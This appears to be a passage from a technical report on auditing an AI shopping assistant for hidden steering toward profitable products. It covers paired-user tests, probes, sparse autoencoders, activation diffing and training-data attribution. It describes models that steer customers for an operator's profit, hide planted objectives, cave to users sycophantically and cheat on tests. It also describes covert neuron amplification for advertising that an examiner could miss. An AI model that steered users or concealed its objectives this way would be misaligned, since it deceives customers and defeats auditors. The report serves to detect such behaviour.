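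Both teams tested instructed steering, since they put the sponsorship in the system prompt. Their results show that this kind of test can catch steering, but not how often models learn to steer from sales records. The customer's protections may not carry over either, because an assistant with learned steering has no instruction to ignore. This difference gives an outside researcher an easy but weak clue. If asking the router assistant to ignore instructions about sponsors removes its preference for H, the cause may be a hidden prompt, but a model might also become more careful with a customer who sounds suspicious.

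### When both users are steered

A paired-user test measures only the difference between two users:

$$D = P(\text{recommends H} \mid \text{trusting user}) - P(\text{recommends H} \mid \text{wary user})$$

Suppose an assistant with no steering would recommend H half the time.

| Assistant | H for wary users | H for trusting users | Difference $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
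| Steers only trusting users | 50% | 80% | 30 points |
| Steers everyone | 80% | 80% | 0 points |

The third assistant steers more than the second but gets the same test result as the honest one, an estimate of zero. If half the shop's customers are trusting, the second assistant earns the retailer an extra $330 per 100 sales and the third an extra $660. Sending more matched pairs would only make the estimate of zero more precise.

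The original router assistant would probably pass the test this way. The shop's page layout showed H to 80% of visitors regardless of how trusting they were, so the model would learn from the sales records to favour H for everyone. Selective steering is more likely if staff pitched H harder to certain customers and the records contain clues about who they were.

In the flight experiments, Grok 4.1 Fast came close to uniform steering. It recommended the sponsored flight to 80% of poorer customers and 83% of customers overall, which implies about 86% for richer ones. That gap of about 6 points is not much larger than the 2 points for Claude 4.5 Opus, which recommended the sponsored flight only 28% of the time overall. The two models would look similar from their gaps alone. Wu and colleagues could tell them apart because they knew the cheaper flight was better for the customer.

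A router test needs a similar standard, and someone with no stake in the sale should set it before seeing any answers. Suppose 200 requests come from customers with large houses, who would again need an $80 extender with H, and an independent network engineer confirms that L is the better choice for them. If the assistant recommends H to 60% of wary users and 60% of trusting users, there is no difference between the two groups, even though 60% of customers received the wrong advice.

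To allow for ordinary mistakes, the tester can again use matching requests for which L is the wrong choice. This doesn't work when the routers are equally good, because neither is the right answer. In that case, the tester has to swap the products' labels or compare the assistant with a model that has no stake in the sale.

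## Looking inside the model for a hidden preference

The product swap, the baseline comparison and the paired-user test all rely on the assistant's answers. Someone with access to the weights can also record the model's activations as it processes the request, change them and see whether the recommendation changes.

Access to the weights also makes small effects easier to measure. A tester can read the probability that the model assigns to each router's name at the point where it picks one, instead of collecting 1,560 answers per arm to tell 50% from 55%. Parikh measured brand preferences this way, and the results mostly agreed with sampled answers, although for one model a shift appeared at different stages of training depending on the method. The tester still needs many differently worded requests.

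### Ordinary recommenders

Suppose the shop's older recommender gives product $i$ the following score for user $u$:

$$\text{score} = b_i + p_u \cdot q_i$$

Here $q_i$ lists the product's traits as numbers, $p_u$ lists how much the user likes each trait, and $b_i$ is the product's general appeal. The recommender chooses between H and L with probabilities proportional to $e^{\text{score}}$. If both routers suit a user equally well, an 80% share for H means $b_H$ exceeds $b_L$ by $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. The tester can look up both values, set them equal and get an even split. But $b_H$ would also be high if customers liked H more, so the tester still has to check whether $b_i$ rises with margin among products of the same quality.

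Other recommenders use features such as brand, seller and warranty. The simplest test is feature removal. The tester keeps the model fixed, replaces one feature with a neutral value or another product's value, and runs the request again. The test fails when several features carry the same information. If the recommender follows the two-out-of-three rule from the product swap, changing any one label has no effect.

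Attribution scores avoid that problem by dividing the whole effect among the features. The best-known version, the Shapley value, comes from game theory:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

$F$ is the set of $n$ features, and $v(S)$ is the share of recommendations a listing gets when the features in $S$ have H's labels and the others have L's. In effect, the tester adds H's labels one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each label raises the share. Under the two-out-of-three rule, the share rises from 20% to 80% when the tester adds the second label. Each of the three labels comes second in two of the six possible orders, so each gets a third of the 60-point increase.

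| Rule the recommender follows | Fall in share when one label changes | Attribution to each label |
|---|---|---|
| Any two of the three labels decide | 0 points | 20 points |
| Each label adds the same pull | 19 points | 20 points |
| Only the brand matters | 60 points for brand, 0 for the others | 60 points for brand, 0 for the others |

The attribution scores cannot distinguish the first two rules, so the tester needs both measurements. Thirty features have more than a billion combinations, so in practice software estimates the scores from a random sample of feature orderings. To look for steering, the tester can add up each product's attribution from labels that customers have no reason to care about, then check whether the total rises with margin.

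### Training a probe for margin

A language model has no $b_H$ to look up. Its information about a router lies in its activations, and a probe is a small classifier that looks for a pattern in them. A tester who has the shop's accounts can train one for margin as follows:

1. Collect about 2,000 product listings and label each one high-margin or low-margin, using margins from the period of the training records.
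2. Run each listing through the assistant and average the activations at one layer, which gives a vector $h$ for the listing.
3. Fit a linear classifier, $P(\text{high margin} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, by choosing the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that make the true labels most probable. The function $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability.
4. Repeat this at several layers, and test each probe on brands and price tiers that it has not seen.

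The usual measure of success is the AUROC, the chance that a random high-margin product scores higher than a random low-margin one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

A random split of the products would put H's brand in both the training and test sets, so the probe could score well by memorising which brands are profitable. Holding out whole brands prevents this. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes another check, which Hewitt and Liang developed for words. For a shop's products, the tester would give each brand a random label shared by all its products. A probe that learns the random labels nearly as well as the real ones is mostly memorising.

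The tester should also train the same probe on the general model from before the retailer's fine-tuning. If the AUROC is 0.85 in both models, the information was available before the model was trained on any sales records, probably because the listings contain it. A probe for margin can detect only proxies for margin, or what the model has learned about particular products.

### Information that is present and information that is used

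A model that reads a listing will represent the warranty whether or not the warranty affects its recommendation, so even a perfect probe would not show that the assistant steers. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) recommends removing or changing the information and checking whether the behaviour changes as expected.

With a linear probe, the tester can do this by editing one direction in the activations. Let $v$ be the probe's weights scaled to length 1, $v = w/\|w\|$, and let $\mu$ be the average activation across all products. To remove the margin information, the tester gives every product the average reading:

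$$h' = h - \bigl[v \cdot (h - \mu)\bigr]\,v$$

To add it, the tester moves the activations along the same direction, with $\lambda$ setting the strength:

$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

The model then continues from $h'$ and writes its answer. The results might look like this.

| Edit to the activations | Recommends H when H and L are equal | Picks the better router when one is clearly better |
|---|---|---|
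| None | 80% | 95% |
| Remove the margin direction | 58% | 94% |
| Add the margin direction to L's listing | 46% | 94% |
| Remove a comparison direction | 79% | 95% |

The last column is a check that the edit has not simply damaged the model. A random direction may be a poor comparison because it may have little effect on the model, so Minder, Dumas and colleagues used the difference between two activations the model produced on ordinary text. Removing one direction can leave the same information in others, so the tester should train a new probe on the edited activations and repeat the removal until no probe succeeds.

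Such edits can change how a model sells. In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) compared the activations of Llama-3.1-8B on 200 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair designed to produce a lie and the other the truth. Moving the activations toward honesty raised the share of honest answers from 20% to 60%, even though the prompt still asked for lies. In simulated sales conversations, the more honest agent generally sold less, but it sold more than agents made equally honest by prompts alone. The model's score on a general knowledge test fell from 61.3% to 59.7%.

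A probe can also find information that has little effect on the model's output. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) separated the model components that fed a probe from those that fed the model's answer. Removing the components that fed only the probe rarely changed the answer, while removing those that fed only the answer changed it every time.

A probe can also miss information that the model uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. At some layers, replacing activations changed the count even though probes could recover little about the count from them. A failed probe for profit margin therefore doesn't rule out that the assistant is steering toward the operator's profit.

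### When margin and price rise together

Suppose half of a shop's 1,000 products have high margins, half are expensive, and the correlation between the two traits is 0.8. Then 90% of the products have both traits or neither.

| | Expensive | Cheap |
|---|---|---|
| High margin | 450 | 50 |
| Low margin | 50 | 450 |

A probe that reads only price would classify 90% of these products correctly by margin. If the tester removed the direction the probe found and the assistant stopped favouring expensive products, the tester would wrongly conclude that the assistant had been choosing products by margin.

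A more accurate probe does not necessarily measure margin alone. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) gives an example in which margin and price are each 1 for high and 0 for low, and the probe's score is margin plus half of price. High-margin products score 1 or 1.5 and low-margin products score 0 or 0.5, so the probe separates the two groups perfectly. Yet changing only the price changes the score by 0.5, half as much as changing only the margin does.

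Klein tested this problem in two language models, using training samples in which two traits matched 90% of the time, as in the shop. One set of probes was meant to detect whether a restaurant review praised the service. Among probes with nearly the same accuracy, changing only the review's opinion of the food moved the service score by 54% to 83% of the gap between the scores for good and bad service in one model, and by 25% to 63% in the other. Probes trained to tell surgeons from nurses were almost perfectly accurate, but changing only the person's gender moved their scores by 9% to 42% of the gap between the two jobs.

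The fault came mainly from the sample used to train the probes. In ordinary Amazon reviews, first-person writing is unrelated to whether the review is negative. When Klein chose a sample that linked the two, the probes for negative reviews also responded to first-person writing. Balanced samples removed most of the systematic error, although some remained in the restaurant reviews.

The shop can balance its sample by using all 50 cheap high-margin products, all 50 expensive low-margin ones, and 50 from each of the two large groups. Price then carries no information about margin, and the accuracy of a probe that uses only price falls from 90% to 50%. This leaves 200 products instead of 1,000, which makes the probe less precise. If that is too few, the tester can train many probes on the full catalogue and keep the one that does best on the 100 mismatched products. Klein found that this kind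 of selection reduced the unwanted response in the most affected probes, with little loss of accuracy. Removing the unwanted trait's direction before training the probe reduced that response further.

The tester has to balance brand, seller and warranty in the same way as price. But if every visible proxy were balanced, the probe would have almost nothing to detect, because margin is visible only through its proxies. A margin probe is therefore most useful for finding which proxies the model represents together. The evidence of steering comes from removing those proxies and checking whether the preference for profitable products shrinks. Even then, the direction could represent H's fame, so the test needs the same mix of pairs as the product swap.

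### Sparse autoencoders

A probe looks for a concept that the tester has named in advance. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a large dictionary of patterns from a model's activations, and the tester searches it for anything relevant. In a common version, the autoencoder turns each activation vector $h$ into a list of feature strengths $f$ and then rebuilds the vector from them:

$$f = \max(0,\; W h + c), \qquad \hat{h} = \sum_i f_i\, d_i + d_0$$

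Each $d_i$ is the direction that belongs to one feature. Training chooses $W$, $c$ and the directions to minimise

$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second keeps most features at zero for each input. People or another language model then label each feature by reading the passages where it is strongest. A feature might respond to wireless range, for example, or to premium brands.

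A tester would list the features that activate more strongly in the router assistant for H than for L when the specifications are equal. The tester would then subtract the suspicious ones, $h' = h - \sum_{i \in S} f_i d_i$, and check whether the assistant still prefers H.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used this method to test which parts of a probe affect a model's answers. They took a probe that reads whether a statement is true and ranked 16,384 features twice, first by how closely each feature matched the probe and then by how strongly the model's true-or-false answer depended on that feature. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both lists. Removing features near the top of both lists changed up to 27% of the model's answers, compared with 6% for features that matched only the probe and 1% for random ones. The gap was narrower on statements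 the researchers had not used to choose the features, at 12.2% against 8.5%.

The changed answers were not more accurate. In one test, 86 went from true to false and 4 from false to true. In the router shop, removing a feature could push recommendations away from H without giving customers better advice.

The dictionary may also lack the feature the tester is looking for, since training does not reward the autoencoder for isolating profitable products. The autoencoder reconstructs the model's activations imperfectly, so a preference could remain in the part it leaves out.

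### Comparing the model before and after fine-tuning

If the retailer kept the general model it started with, the tester can run the same text through both versions and subtract the activations. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, did this with 10,000 passages unrelated to the fine-tuning. They averaged the difference at each of the first five tokens:

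$$\bar{\delta} = \text{average of } \left(h^{\text{tuned}} - h^{\text{original}}\right)$$

The researchers translated $\bar{\delta}$ into the words it made most likely, and added a multiple of it to the model's activations while the model wrote. For a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks" and "investing", and with the addition, the model responded to a request for a joke about a barista with advice to triple the risk. A language-model agent given these clues identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 models. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with ten times as many exchanges.

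On the router assistant, this comparison would probably reveal that the retailer had trained it to sell electronics, which everybody knows. A more useful version would compare the two routers within each model:

$$D = \left[h^{\text{tuned}}_H - h^{\text{tuned}}_L\right] - \left[h^{\text{original}}_H - h^{\text{original}}_L\right]$$

Anything that fine-tuning added for both routers cancels out, and so does any difference between them that the general model already represented, such as H's fame. The tester can then restore the general model's value along $D$ and leave everything else as it was:

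$$h' = h^{\text{tuned}} + \frac{D \cdot (h^{\text{original}} - h^{\text{tuned}})}{\|D\|^2}\, D$$

Suppose the general model recommends H 55% of the time and the assistant recommends it 80% of the time. If this edit lowers the assistant's rate to 58%, most of the preference that came from fine-tuning depends on that direction.

This router version is untested, but Minder and colleagues used the same kind of replacement to check that $\bar{\delta}$ affected their models. The results were less clear for a small Gemma model, because fine-tuning had changed its activations so much that replacing them along almost any direction did some damage.

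### Turning up a brand from inside

In *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions*, Yun, Xu and colleagues (May 2026) show that an operator could promote a brand without changing the prompt or retraining the model. They propose that advertisers bid to amplify the neurons (individual units inside the model) linked to their brands.

To find those neurons, they gave the model sentences that called for the brand name and calculated an attribution score for each neuron:

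$$A_i = h_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial \log P(\text{brand} \mid \alpha h_i)}{\partial(\alpha h_i)}\, d\alpha$$

The calculation raises the neuron from zero to its normal activation $h_i$ in small steps and adds up the effect on the probability of the brand name. The researchers averaged the score over several sentences and subtracted the neuron's average score for competing brands, so that a neuron for hotels in general would not count as a neuron for Hyatt.

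They then doubled the activation of the highest-scoring neurons while the model wrote its answer. Across 100 pairs of advertisers and three open models, amplifying more of a brand's neurons, up to 800, made the model mention that brand more often. Multiplying the activations by 1.5 or less had little effect, and tripling them often made the model repeat brand names over and over. In one example, a user asked where to donate after a humanitarian crisis. Amplifying 200 neurons made the answer give more detail about the Red Cross and include its web address. Amplifying 700 also made the Red Cross appear much earlier in the answer.

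This is instructed steering, since the operator would sell the promotion. It shows that a model can have internal controls specific to a brand, but not that training on sales records strengthens them. A tester could try the reverse on the router assistant by weakening the neurons tied to H, but a fall in recommendations would be weak evidence of a hidden preference, because the model may need the same neurons to mention H at all.

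The amplification takes place in the software that runs the model, so an examiner who inspected only a firm's stored weights and system prompt would miss it. The examiner should also run the supplied weights separately and check that the answers match the live assistant's.

### Audits of models with planted behaviours

Several research groups have tested whether auditors can find a behaviour that someone else planted in a model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit the biases of a reward model and conceal this. Four teams investigated without knowing what they were looking for, and three found the hidden objective. According to *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026), one of several techniques that helped teams succeed was inspecting the features of sparse autoencoders,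 which requires access to the model's activations. Other methods in the exercise didn't need this access, such as having the model write the user's next message, which can reveal what its training conversations were about.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) turned this into a larger test with 56 models in *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, subtle self-promotion and a secret loyalty to Russia's interests. They taught each behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, then used two methods to train the models not to admit to it. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses per investigation.

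| What the agent had in addition to ordinary chat | Found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the answer, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Edits to the activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools all worked from the model's outputs. Tools that used the model's internals raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and received the weaker training against admitting what they had learned. These tools made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations and received the same weaker training, and they slightly lowered success on models with the stronger training.

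Some tools produced useful evidence that the agent failed to use. In one case, a sparse autoencoder found features related to programming competitions in a model that cheated on programming tests, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles. Other tools misled the agent. Models edited to be more honest often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating these false admissions.

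A failed audit may also mean that the planted behaviour was weak. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 smaller AuditBench models. Only 7 showed the planted behaviour in more than half of the relevant answers and clearly more often than the original model. A retailer that trains a copy to steer, as a positive control, should check that the copy steers before relying on it.

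The router tester has an easier task than these agents because the tester already knows which behaviour to look for. Even so, reading activations may not help much. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected unexpected behaviours that nobody had planted and found their causes by editing the prompts. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a piece of code in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed two variables. Another model then had to predict whether such an edit would change the behaviour. Three tools for reading activations, including sparse autoencoders, gave it no advantage over reading the conversation.

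The tools' output usually included both the cause and the behaviour but almost never connected them. One tool's descriptions connected them for only 0.6% of the edits that worked. Karvonen and colleagues did not let the predictor change the activations, because that would have come close to running the experiment itself. Their result is therefore evidence against reading activations alone, but not against removing a direction and watching the recommendations. It also suggests that testers should start with a clean product swap if they can run one, and look inside the model when a swap is impractical or the assistant seems to recognise the test.

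### Asking the model directly

Asking the assistant whether it favours H is easy but unreliable. AuditBench models rarely admit to their behaviour because the researchers trained them not to. A retailer's assistant would have no such training, but models often fail to describe a learned behaviour even without it. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted behaviours in Qwen3 models of three sizes without training the models to hide them. When asked, the models described these behaviours less than 10% of the time.

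The team then trained models to answer such questions better. They made hundreds of copies of one model, each with a known behaviour, such as always choosing the cheapest home. They trained a single small add-on, the introspection adapter, to make every copy describe its own behaviour. On Qwen3 models, the adapter raised the share of correct descriptions to between 38% and 77%, and the largest model did best.

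On AuditBench, an agent with the adapter found the planted behaviour 59% of the time. Shenoy and colleagues compare this with 53% for the next-best tool, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58% for text completion with a helper model, so the adapter's advantage may be very small. With the adapter, a copy of the model from the Marks experiment revealed 16 of 52 behaviours, compared with 2 without it, but it never revealed the objective behind them. A router assistant with the adapter might similarly report that it likes H's brand and long warranties without connecting either to profit.

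The adapter can also report behaviours that a model doesn't have. It described deliberate underperformance in 15.8% of answers from models that had other planted faults but not that one. A retailer would need to confirm any reported preference with a product swap.

### How far planted habits resemble a learned preference

No one has published an audit of the internals of a model trained on real sales logs, so the evidence for these methods comes mostly from behaviours that researchers planted. Researchers usually plant a behaviour by fine-tuning a finished model on a few thousand examples that are all about the same thing. Minder and colleagues found that this leaves unusually clear traces. Broad training in conversation left little or no trace, and mixing in an equal amount of unrelated text weakened the traces so much that their agent mostly failed.

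Szablewski and colleagues tested the difference with three behaviours. One was an unstated preference for Italian food, which is probably the closest published parallel to a preference for H. They used different methods to train models to show each behaviour about equally often. The behaviour was often harder to detect when they mixed it into the model's ordinary training data instead of adding it at the end. It was generally much harder to detect in models that had learned it by imitating another model. Sparse autoencoders gave little useful signal, so the researchers left them out of the main results. The models had only about one billion parameters, so the differences may not be the same size in a commercial assistant.

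A preference can also form with almost no examples of it in the data, as Parikh found for brands. Other choices shifted too. When someone asked for a sauce, one open model's probability of choosing pesto rose from 5% to 27% after training to answer questions, then to 67% after training on which of two answers was better. A shift like this may not have a distinct internal feature for a tester to find.

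The router assistant probably falls between these cases. Its fine-tuning resembles the training used to plant a behaviour, because it came last and dealt only with shopping. But the assistant also learned from each sales record about customers' needs, product specifications and how to hold a conversation. The preference for H came only from the proportions in which the two routers appeared, so its trace is probably weaker than that of a behaviour present in every example. However, nobody trained the assistant to hide the preference.

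The retailer can measure how likely the internal tests are to succeed by running them on its positive controls. If the tests detect the preference in a copy trained on records that gave H 80% of the exposure, but not in a copy trained on records that gave it 60%, then finding no preference in the real assistant would rule out only strong steering.

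## Tracing a preference back to the training data

A test can show that the router assistant favours H without showing why. The preference could have come from the page layout, the staff, the reward, or the general model that the retailer started with. Five kinds of test, listed below roughly in order of cost, can narrow down the source.

All figures for the router shop in this section are illustrative. In this version, 7,400 of 10,000 visitors saw H and 14% of them bought it, while 2,600 saw L and 10% bought it. That gives 1,036 sales of H and 260 of L. The assistant trained on those sales recommends H 80% of the time.

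### Before and after each training stage

Developers train language models in stages and can save a copy, called a checkpoint, after each stage. A tester sends the same requests to every checkpoint and looks for the stage at which the share of recommendations going to H jumps. Suppose the general model recommends H 55% of the time, the version fine-tuned on sales records 78%, and the final assistant, after reinforcement learning on completed purchases, 80%. In that case, most of the increase happened during fine-tuning.

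Parikh used this approach to find where brand preferences arise in three open models. Each model has a checkpoint from the end of each of four training stages: training on general text (which produces the base model), fine-tuning on example answers, preference training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning. Parikh gave every checkpoint a list of three brands, started its reply with "I'd pick", and measured the probability of each brand coming next. The list included the brand that models usually name first and the one they usually pick when giving advice. Parikh used both list orders because base models favour whichever brand comes first.

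The table shows how often each model chose the usual advice pick over the usual first name, averaged over the 26 product categories where the two differ.

| Model | Base model | After example answers | Change during preference training (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 58% | 52% | +24 points (16 to 33) |
| Tulu 3 8B | 54% | 58% | +11 points (6 to 16) |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 63% | 57% | +16 points (7 to 25) |

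Reinforcement learning changed the shares little. The base models already associated certain brands with recommendations. Tulu's base model completed "If you want a good web browser, I recommend" with Firefox in 13 of 20 samples, and "A well-known web browser is" with Chrome in 10. Preference training seems to have strengthened such associations.

There is little evidence on why models prefer particular brands. GPT-4o rated the answers in Tulu's preference data, and preference training moved Tulu's picks 8 points toward the brands that GPT-4o recommends. A similar test on the two OLMo models found no clear shift. All three models come from one lab and share much of their training recipe, so brand preferences may arise at a different stage in other labs' models. Across the wider group of 102 models, recommendations didn't consistently favour the models' makers. Anthropic's models recommended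 Claude as an AI assistant in 92% of answers, compared with 15% for other labs' models, but Google's models recommended Google search and Chrome less often than other labs' models did.

Other traits arise at different stages of training. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured how often OLMo 3 7B gave up a correct answer when the user objected. The rate rose from 12% to 32% during preference training. *Value Drifts* (2025) found that fine-tuning on example answers instead established a model's stance on topics such as abortion, and that preference training barely changed it.

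A small increase at one stage can also be misleading, because each stage starts from the model the previous one produced. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) therefore includes models trained along five paths that skipped or reordered stages. In the router shop, reinforcement learning added only 2 points to H's share, but it started from a model that already recommended H 78% of the time. The retailer could apply the same reinforcement learning directly to the general model. If H's share rose from 55% to 70%, that would be evidence that the reward can create much of the preference by itself.

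### Auditing the sales records

Next, the tester matches each sales record with the exposure log and the product's margin at the time, then looks for links among the three.

| Comparison | Router shop | Possible source |
|---|---|---|
| Share of visitors who saw each router | 74% H, 26% L | Page layout, or an earlier model's recommendations |
| Purchases per 100 visitors who saw it | 14 for H, 10 for L | Staff pitches, or differences in who saw H |
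| Returns per 100 sales | 5 for each | A label that counts bad sales as successes (no sign of it here) |
| Average reward per sale | 1 for each | A reward for bigger sales (no sign of it here) |

The log should list everything the customer saw, because a product also sells better when it is shown beside less appealing ones. Counting how often a product appeared would miss this effect, which Krause and Oosterhuis (2025) treat as a separate form of exposure bias in *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options*. *MELODI* (2026) acknowledges that its industrial product-ranking model learned from purchases that reflect the exposure and position biases of the system that chose what to display.

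An audit can find a link that the model could have learned, but it can't show whether the model learned it. If the audit finds no link, the data could still be the cause. Blank and colleagues searched OLMo's roughly 260,000 preference pairs and found only 11 in which a user corrected a fact, none of which showed the model wrongly giving in. The model's tendency to give in still more than doubled, even though the preferred answers agreed with the user slightly less often than the rejected ones did (5.9% against 6.4%).

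The likely source was the models that wrote the answers. In about half the pairs, one model wrote every preferred answer and another wrote every rejected one, and the first model was 22.5 times as likely to give in to users. A retailer should therefore record who or what wrote each example reply. If an older assistant wrote them, the new one might pick up its preference for H from replies that look neutral.

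### Estimating which records mattered

Training-data attribution estimates how much each training record contributed to a particular answer. Most methods build on a formula of this kind:

$$\text{influence}(z, q) \approx g_q^{\top}\, C^{-1}\, g_z$$

Here $g_z$ lists how a small change in each of the model's weights would affect its error on training record $z$, and $g_q$ does the same for the answer $q$. The matrix $C$ adjusts for how sharply the training error curves in each direction. A high score means learning from the record pushed the model toward the answer. To study steering, the tester would calculate $g_q$ from the difference between the model's errors on "H" and "L", so that the effects of records from which the model only learned about routers in general cancel out.

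To check such estimates, researchers remove records, retrain the model and see what changes. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dattri-LLM*, did this with OLMo 3 7B and 512 short passages, removing each of 50 passages in turn. The correlation between estimated and actual effects ranged from 0.30 to 0.63 depending on the method, where 1 would be perfect. The most accurate method took 170 seconds to trace 64 answers on one B200, a high-end data-centre chip, and would need about six hours for 65,000 records if the time grew in proportion to their number. The slowest took 3,444 seconds and reached only 0.40. For GPT-2, which has about one-sixtieth as many parameters, the best correlation was 0.85, but that method ran out of memory on the larger models.

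Tracing a preference to particular sales records is hard because so many of them teach the same thing. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on invented facts and checked whether attribution could find the documents that taught each one. A method called TRAK found the document about 90% of the time when only one stated the fact, but it found fewer than 10% of the documents when 50 did. EK-FAC, which takes more compute, fell from 70% to 45%. Changing how the scores were calculated, and counting only the most relevant words in each document, improved six methods by 35 to 72 percentage points. Simple keyword matching also did well, but in the router shop it would return all 1,036 sales of H.

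The assistant learned to prefer H from the proportions in the sales data, not from any single sale, so it makes more sense to add up the scores for groups of records, such as all sales under one page layout or by one salesperson.

Attribution has worked when a recognisable set of records caused the behaviour. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* examined OLMo 2 7B, which had begun to comply with some harmful requests after preference training. The researchers used the model's activations to rank 378,000 preference pairs. Removing the top 30,000 pairs and retraining cut the behaviour by 63%, and swapping their better and worse labels instead cut it by 78%. Removing all answers from four of the 20 models that had supplied them cut it by 84%. The ranking took about 12 hours on one H100 chip and cost about $30, compared with 128 hours for a gradient-based method.

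Blank and colleagues applied the same method to OLMo 3 7B's tendency to give in to users, but removing 60,000 pairs did not reduce it. Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, had similar trouble reducing seven broader habits, such as telling users that their feelings are valid. They ranked 25,000 training documents in several ways, removed the top 10% and retrained. For most habits, this worked no better than removing documents at random. Even deleting every bold marker from the training data did not reduce the number of answers that used bold type.

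Their methods did work on a positive control. A model trained on 6,000 documents of risky financial advice mixed with 6,000 ordinary ones misbehaved in 19% of answers. Removing the 6,000 documents that a judge model ranked highest reduced this to zero. Removing documents by their EK-FAC ranking, which took about two hours to compute on eight H200 chips in the main experiment, reduced it only to 12%, little better than the 14% from random removal.

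Rosser and Lee suspect that many of the habits already existed in the model and that fine-tuning brought them out. A retailer can test this by fine-tuning the general model only on its records for kitchen appliances. If that raises H's share well above 55%, router sales do not fully explain the preference.

Attribution is harder still in reinforcement learning. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) planted a behaviour by giving extra reward to certain responses. In two of three training runs, simply ranking training steps by gradient size, without considering the behaviour, matched or beat the best method designed to trace it. The methods could find the steps that had changed the model, but they could not reliably find the responses that had taught the behaviour.

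*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever attribution method supports their claim. Because an operator has an obvious reason to do this, the tester should choose the method in advance and try it on a positive control. Even then, the highest-scoring groups of records are only candidates for a retraining test.

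### Retraining on changed records

Retraining gives much stronger evidence. The retailer fine-tunes several copies of the same general model with identical settings and changes only the records.

**Correcting exposure.** The retailer gives each sale of H a weight of 1/0.74, or about 1.35, and each sale of L a weight of 1/0.26, or about 3.85. The weighted totals are 1,400 and 1,000, and the new copy recommends H 58% of the time. The 22-point fall is the part of the preference that came from how often each router appeared. Because the shop had no earlier assistant, this part came from the page layout rather than a feedback loop. The remaining 1.4 to 1 preference could again reflect pitches, customers or quality.

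A simulation can test whether the correction for exposure works. Krause and Oosterhuis simulated the choices of 500 users among 500 items and made two datasets that differed only in exposure, with 25 items appearing 1.9 times as often in one as in the other. They trained the same kind of model on each dataset. If the correction works, the 25 items should get the same average rank in both models. Models built on a wrong assumption about how users choose between options were more vulnerable to exposure bias.

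To test whether the label caused the preference, the retailer replaces it, counting a sale as a success only if the customer kept the router and was still satisfied six months later. If the two routers do equally well, H's share stays at 80% and the label was not the cause. If customers had returned 25% of H and 5% of L, the successes would be 777 and 247, and H's share would fall to about 76%. *RLHS* (2025) argues for using later feedback to train advice chatbots, because rewarding a chatbot for immediate satisfaction gives it an incentive to raise users' expectations. The paper uses simulated outcomes, but a shop can use real returns.

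**Shuffling the margins.** If the reward includes profit, the retailer can reassign margins at random across products and retrain. A preference that follows the new margins came from the reward. The router assistant learned from purchases alone, so its training data has no margin figures to shuffle. The retailer can instead swap every label that identifies H and L in the sales records, then retrain. If the preference came from the records, the retrained assistant should recommend L about 80% of the time. If it still favours H, the preference probably came from the general model.

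Blank and colleagues trained one model on the original labels and another with the better and worse labels reversed. The first gave in to users 35% of the time, and the second did so 0.6% of the time. This is strong evidence that the data caused the behaviour, even though filtering had failed to find the examples responsible.

### Randomising what customers see

To investigate the remaining 58%, the shop runs a trial in which each visitor has an equal chance of seeing H or L, while staff go on selling as before. About 13% of the visitors who see each router buy it. The shop trains a new copy on these sales, and this copy recommends H 51% of the time.

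| Training records | Recommends H | What the change suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Original sales | 80% | |
| Original sales, corrected for exposure | 58% | 22 points came from how often each router appeared |
| Sales under random display | 51% | 7 points came from which customers saw H |

If staff pitches had caused the 7 points, H would have kept selling better during the trial and the new copy would have stayed near 58%. This assumes that staff behaved normally. Salespeople who knew about the trial may have held back, so the shop could also assign sales scripts at random.

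The split depends slightly on the order of the corrections. If the retailer could first remove the difference between customers, H's share would fall from 80% to 74%, leaving 23 points for exposure.

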